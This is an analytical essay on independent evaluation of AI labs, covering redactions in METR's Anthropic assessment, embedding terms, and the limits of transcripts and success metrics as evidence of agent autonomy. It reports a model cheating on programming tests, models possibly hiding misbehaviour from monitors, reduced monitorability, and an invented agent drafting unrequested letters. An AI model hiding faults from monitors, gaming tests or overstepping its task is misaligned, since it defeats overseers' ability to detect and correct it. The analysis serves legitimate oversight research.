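In its longest engagement in the table, METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae reports that METR had access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in reaching them.

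According to a German translation of METR's redaction statement, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

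The loss matters more because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Another expert might have read it differently. METR concluded, without much confidence, that it saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next year. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers who suspect there is one therefore have little to check. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

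Still, the Anthropic report is more useful than the summary of the OpenAI pilot in one respect. Its readers know roughly what kind of important evidence is missing, so they can trust the conclusions less.

### Trade secrets and independence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

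This argument is serious here because it is hard to explain what speeds up AI research without helping others do it. It would apply much less to evidence that an agent had deceived its user. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the redactions. A reader can't tell which redactions prevent a dangerous race and which protect the company's lead.

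Companies also fear that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reports that companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would reduce leaks but also make it harder for one person to compare the companies.

METR (2026) already restricts which researchers can read transcripts from which models, and allows access to most of its services only from approved devices. The companies' concern is still reasonable. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier that year and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

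The argument for independence starts with the company's power to choose the evaluator and control the access the evaluator needs. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this access "comes at a cost". Money is a smaller problem for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models.

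METR has been unusually frank about how its relationships with companies affect its judgement. For the Frontier Risk Report, it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relationships, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment. A commenter on METR's summary concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

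Leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a legislator or customer would want to know if one company monitored its agents much worse than the others did. All of these choices favour the companies, so a lack of criticism in such a report is weak evidence that there was nothing to criticise.

METR does publish criticism. In its May 2026 review, it found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). METR thought the staff survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its question wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR had reasons to soften this finding, which makes it easier to trust.

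### Attempts to agree on common terms

A standard called AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Companies and evaluators were still negotiating these matters case by case a year later. The White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

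Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October METR proposed terms that companies should accept. Companies would allow private interviews with staff, because an employee may be less candid with a manager in the room. They would also allow timely publication, since a report on a monitoring system can be out of date within weeks. OpenAI, for instance, was expanding its system while METR and Redwood were testing it. Finally, companies would let evaluators disclose the limits on their access and any redactions. METR's report on Anthropic three weeks later largely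 did so, but it also showed that disclosing a redaction is a poor substitute for showing the redacted evidence.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators work inside the company with an employee's level of access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

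The negotiations that followed were more difficult. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

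On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on architecture could matter for anyone who relies on chains of thought, since a looped design like GPT-6 Astra's lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down.

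Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require redactions in "narrow, predefined categories" (translated from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. As written, these terms are better than those of the August to October assessment, which McCandlish describes as separate, but how much better depends on what the categories cover. Anthropic gives information about computing and training as examples of what it can't share publicly. If the categories include those, METR could lose much the same evidence again.

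Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Anthropic compares this scheme to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. That comparison is too favorable, because Anthropic invited METR, whereas banks can't choose their regulators.

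OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, which is less access than an employee has. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise. It also calls this a first phase, so it may extend the access later.

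The publication terms are a clear improvement on the July pilot, at least for Apollo. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether anyone would detect it if they did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

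A stricter rule applies to what employees say. If, for example, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its failures, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against misunderstandings and gossip, but asking for confirmation may reveal which engineer talked, and engineers who know that may say less.

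## How far transcripts can establish an agent's autonomy

Even an evaluator who has every transcript and is free to publish still has to get from a record of what an agent did to a claim about how autonomous the system is. In an invented example, an agent repairs a payroll program overnight. The transcript contains no human message between the first instruction and the final answer, and the repair works. The company concludes that it has a system that can repair its software by itself. That conclusion rests on five premises:

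1. The record is complete.
2. The reasoning the agent wrote contributed to what it did.
3. The monitor read the record correctly.
4. Neither people nor instructions supplied the decisive steps.
5. The agent would behave the same way in other conditions.

### What would defeat each premise

The payroll record would be incomplete if an engineer had launched the agent 20 times and kept only the run that worked. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. People may also do part of the work after the transcript ends. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with the interface that customers' own software uses to access its models. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that appears to work alone on that interface may have a human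 reviewer the company can't see.

The best checks on whether transcripts are complete are records the agent can't edit, such as server logs and a list of every run launched. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code used to run the agent, which requires no transcripts. That code could show a step where the agent waits for a person's approval, but not whether the person reads anything before approving.

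The agent may have written that it traced the fault through the tax tables when it had in fact recognised a common bug straight away. Rerunning the task without the tax tables would show whether they mattered. An evaluator can judge whether the agent needed help without assuming that its written reasoning is accurate, but a claim about why the agent acted depends on that assumption.

Monitors can misjudge whether a person was involved in an agent's actions. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million tool calls, and it classified 73% as having some human involvement. People checked a sample and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it might count a customer's message as involvement when the agent was only moderating that message. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human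 involvement as upper limits. Human checks of this kind are the obvious remedy. The monitor also needs to be strong enough for the agent it is reading, since METR found that detection depended on their relative strength.

An agent's instructions can supply a decisive step even if nobody intervenes during the task. If the bug report named the faulty line, the agent was spared the harder part of the job, which was finding it. Deleting that detail and rerunning the task, as in the changed-prompt test, would show how much it had helped. But if the company had trained the model on the same program, the help would come from training, and no change to the prompt could remove it.

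Finally, the payroll program came with tests that let the agent check each attempt, and many jobs have nothing similar. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a good way to check whether success carries over to such jobs. The team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both attempts.

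The agents worked without help, and the team spent more than a hundred hours reading their logs to find out what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left over half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, this is better evidence about open-ended work than another set of automatically scored tasks would be.

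Doubts about the premises add up. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of the five can be only 59% sure of them all if the errors are independent, and only 50% in the worst case. A narrower claim therefore helps. "Nobody helped the agent with this repair" requires a complete record, a correct reading and no decisive steps from outside, but it doesn't depend on the agent's stated reasons or on what it would do elsewhere. The evaluator could be 73% sure of that claim if the errors are independent, or 70% in the worst case.

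### When a later model shows fewer faults

METR worries that a model with far fewer visible faults than GPT-5.6 Sol might have learned to hide them. Evidence can count against this worry, as a calculation with invented numbers shows, but the argument needs some care. If visible faults are bad and their absence is always worse, no model can pass. Suppose an evaluator considers three possibilities before testing a new model, and the test then finds no faults.

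| Possibility | Before the test | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves visibly | 70% | 0% |
| The model behaves well | 25% | 83% |
| The model misbehaves and hides it | 5% | 17% |

The clean result rules out visible misbehaviour, which raises the chances of hidden misbehaviour and of no misbehaviour by the same factor. The chance of hidden misbehaviour more than triples, as METR feared, but the chance of any misbehaviour falls from 75% to 17%. With these numbers, the evaluator should be more worried overall only if hidden misbehaviour is more than six times as harmful as the visible kind. That is plausible for catastrophic misalignment, which METR had in mind, but much less plausible for a model that cheats on programming tests.

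The table also assumes that the test would never catch a model that hides its misbehaviour. If the evaluator knew that the monitors would catch such a model 80% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance of hidden misbehaviour from 5% to 4%. A clean result is therefore more reassuring when the catch rate is higher, but rates measured with planted side tasks may overstate how often monitors would catch a model that learned in training to hide things.

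According to The Decoder, METR was also somewhat reassured by how obvious Sol's faults were, because this suggested that evaluators would catch more serious problems too. But an agent may cheat openly because it predicts that nobody will object, and it could still hide actions it predicts people would stop. It is reassuring, though, that OpenAI's own monitoring caught the cheating and that OpenAI told METR about it. GPT-6 Astra comes closest so far to the case METR described, because OpenAI reported that it had both fewer flags for serious misbehaviour and lower monitorability.

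### Counting human involvement

Companies have tried hardest to measure the premise about decisive steps, usually by recording how long agents work and how often people step in. Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell a little.

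Anthropic warns that these numbers aren't comparable to METR's time-horizon estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because turn length measures how long the agent works and a time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person. A faster agent looks less autonomous by turn length because it finishes the same work sooner. Anthropic sells a mode that runs 2.5 times as fast, which would shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if turn length depended only on the model's speed. METR's agents also work alone on tasks without real consequences, while Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it.

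Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. Its better evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as one would expect if the agent needed less help. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and which succeeded, and people who trust an agent more may also step in less often than they should.

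Different counts can suggest opposite conclusions about autonomy. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. By that measure, experience brings more autonomy, but the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and watch for problems instead. This seems likely, although experienced users may also have harder tasks.

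These counts don't measure how demanding the work is. Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a computer system was running averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. An agent can do both tasks all day without direction, even though neither would take a person long.

Anthropic concludes more broadly that autonomy is a characteristic of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model. The user's habits and the product's design shape it as much as the model does. This is right about the autonomy an agent exercises. The same model can work alone in one deployment and wait for permission before every command in another, so a transcript from the second is weak evidence of what would happen in the first. An agent's ability to work without help is closer to a property of the model and its scaffold, but measuring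 it requires a test in which nobody helps.

### OpenAI's figures on delegated research

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success did not show that an agent had worked alone, because over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

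In November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of work affected success as much as its length did. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research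 infrastructure.

The highest rates are for monitoring and answering questions, where a person usually decides what to do next. An agent monitoring a training run only has to report that something is going wrong, whereas one that launches a run or writes the code that serves a model has much more to get right. TechRadar also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Those corrections may come too late for a classifier to count.

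OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may reflect a change in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The effect could be large. If agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring jobs and 25% for coding jobs, their overall rate is 36% when researchers give them 20 monitoring jobs and 80 coding jobs. With 40 and 60, it is 47%, although the agents haven't improved. A change in delegation could also lower the overall rate, if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

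OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two models came from, which is more direct evidence about initiative than any success rate. The researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

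That second account is hard to score because the person had the idea, but the agent supplied what may have been the decisive step. A count of who proposed what would misrepresent their contributions. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. All these accounts are recollections, and people may remember their own ideas better than an agent's, so transcripts of the conversations would be a useful check.

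### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic publishes a different kind of measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Work counts if it reaches a level the company calls AL4, which the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* as Claude doing the research end to end with humans still supervising. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

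"Leads" therefore describes who carries out the work. Claude could lead a project even if a researcher had chosen the question, set the budget and decided what would count as an answer. The index is evidence about how much Claude relied on help, and it depends on a model's judgement of how much the supervisor contributed. Claude's share also depends on the unit used to measure it. If Claude led 26 out of 100 projects, but those projects took up a tenth of the working hours, its share would be 26% by projects and 10% by hours.

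METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. thezvi quotes its main findings. METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and its best guess was about 80%, according to Rodriguez.

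Most of that contribution was not autonomous. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish summarised the finding in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The speed of research is a poor measure of the agents' autonomy, because research can evidently go twice as fast while people still supply many of the decisive steps.

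In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much higher estimates, saying they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both figures can be right. If AI made 55% of the necessary work go 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast, because the unchanged 45% would take up most of the time. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which was one of the doubts METR had raised in May about Anthropic's staff survey.

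Others have questioned the doubling. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that part of the rise in test scores was a one-off gain from the much larger training run behind Mythos, and that without it progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. Rodriguez reports both views. Shlegeris is right that METR had other reasons, but outsiders can't weigh them, so Ord's figure remains a reasonable reading of the public evidence.

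The doubling matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold at two years of progress in one year, which triggers stronger security and monitoring. In August the company said that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the threshold. A company can do so without having an agent that does important research alone.

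### Naam's argument from real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the time horizons on METR's chart. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He says the gap is growing, because the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

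Naam notes that METR and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, had already acknowledged that an expert on a project might be up to ten times as fast as the skilled newcomers METR timed, which would explain part of this gap. He answers that his gaps are far more than tenfold. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing 33 by those ratios leaves a gap of about two to seven times, which messier tasks might explain.

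The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. A curve of METR's kind drawn through OpenAI's figures for March and October, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups of tasks, gives these rough horizons:

| Chance of success | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the pace on METR's own chart, while the 80% horizon has hardly moved. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values are little more than guesses because they lie far below the shortest tasks in either group. Still, the curves suggest how Naam could be right about slow progress at 80% while agents were improving quickly on longer work.

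One possible reason is that some real tasks fail whatever the agent does. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, but the result will depend heavily on how many requests he assumes are impossible.

A large gap remains even at a 50% success rate. If the benchmark horizon at 80% is nine hours, and 50% horizons are about five times as long, as Kwa and colleagues typically found, the benchmark predicts around 45 hours, roughly twenty times the little more than two hours that OpenAI's figures suggest. Naam seems right that nobody should read a time horizon as the length of job that an AI company can leave to an agent. But his evidence doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. It also doesn't refute METR's findings at Anthropic, since agents that are reliable only for minutes can still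 speed up research if people use a great many of them. Naam also cites a more direct challenge to METR's view of what caused the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

### An eight-hour task with three corrections

An invented case shows why it helps to score the three kinds of autonomy separately. A museum asks an agent to move its catalogue into a new database, a job that would take a skilled person eight hours. The agent takes 38 minutes, and a curator corrects it three times:

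- After six minutes, she explains that "c. 1850" means an approximate date.
- After 20 minutes, she sees that the agent is dropping the donors' limits on lending, and tells it to keep them.
- After 35 minutes, she corrects the spelling of a heading.

The museum accepts the finished catalogue. To find out how much each correction mattered, an evaluator replays the run 20 times from just before it, leaving the correction out. The agent works out the dates in 18 of 20 replays but notices the lending limits in only 1 of 20. The misspelt heading makes no difference, because the museum would have accepted the catalogue with it. If these chances are independent, the agent would have completed the job without any help about 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05).

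The agent also drafted unrequested letters asking 30 donors to relax their limits, but didn't send them. In its instructions, the museum had mentioned that it hoped to lend more objects. The agent drafted letters in 14 out of 20 reruns with that sentence in the prompt, and in one rerun without it.

| Property | Score | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Eight hours of human work, completed with help | A skilled person's time and the museum's verdict |
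| Independence from help | Three corrections, one of them decisive; about a 5% chance of success alone | The whole transcript and the replays |
| Initiative | One unrequested step, mostly prompted by a wish the museum had expressed | The full prompt and the reruns |

The curator spent 12 minutes on her three corrections, or 2.5% of the time the job would have taken a person. Without one particular correction, the agent would nearly always have failed, so the time she spent understates how much it depended on her. The number of corrections overstates it, because the other two hardly mattered.

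Existing measures would record this run differently. It would not count as a success when calculating a time horizon, because the agent had help. OpenAI's September figures would count it as a successful task with at least one intervention. Claude Code's timer would show four turns, the longest lasting 15 minutes. The museum could truthfully say that an agent had done a day's work in under 40 minutes, but the agent would probably lose the lending limits if it were left to do the next catalogue overnight without help.
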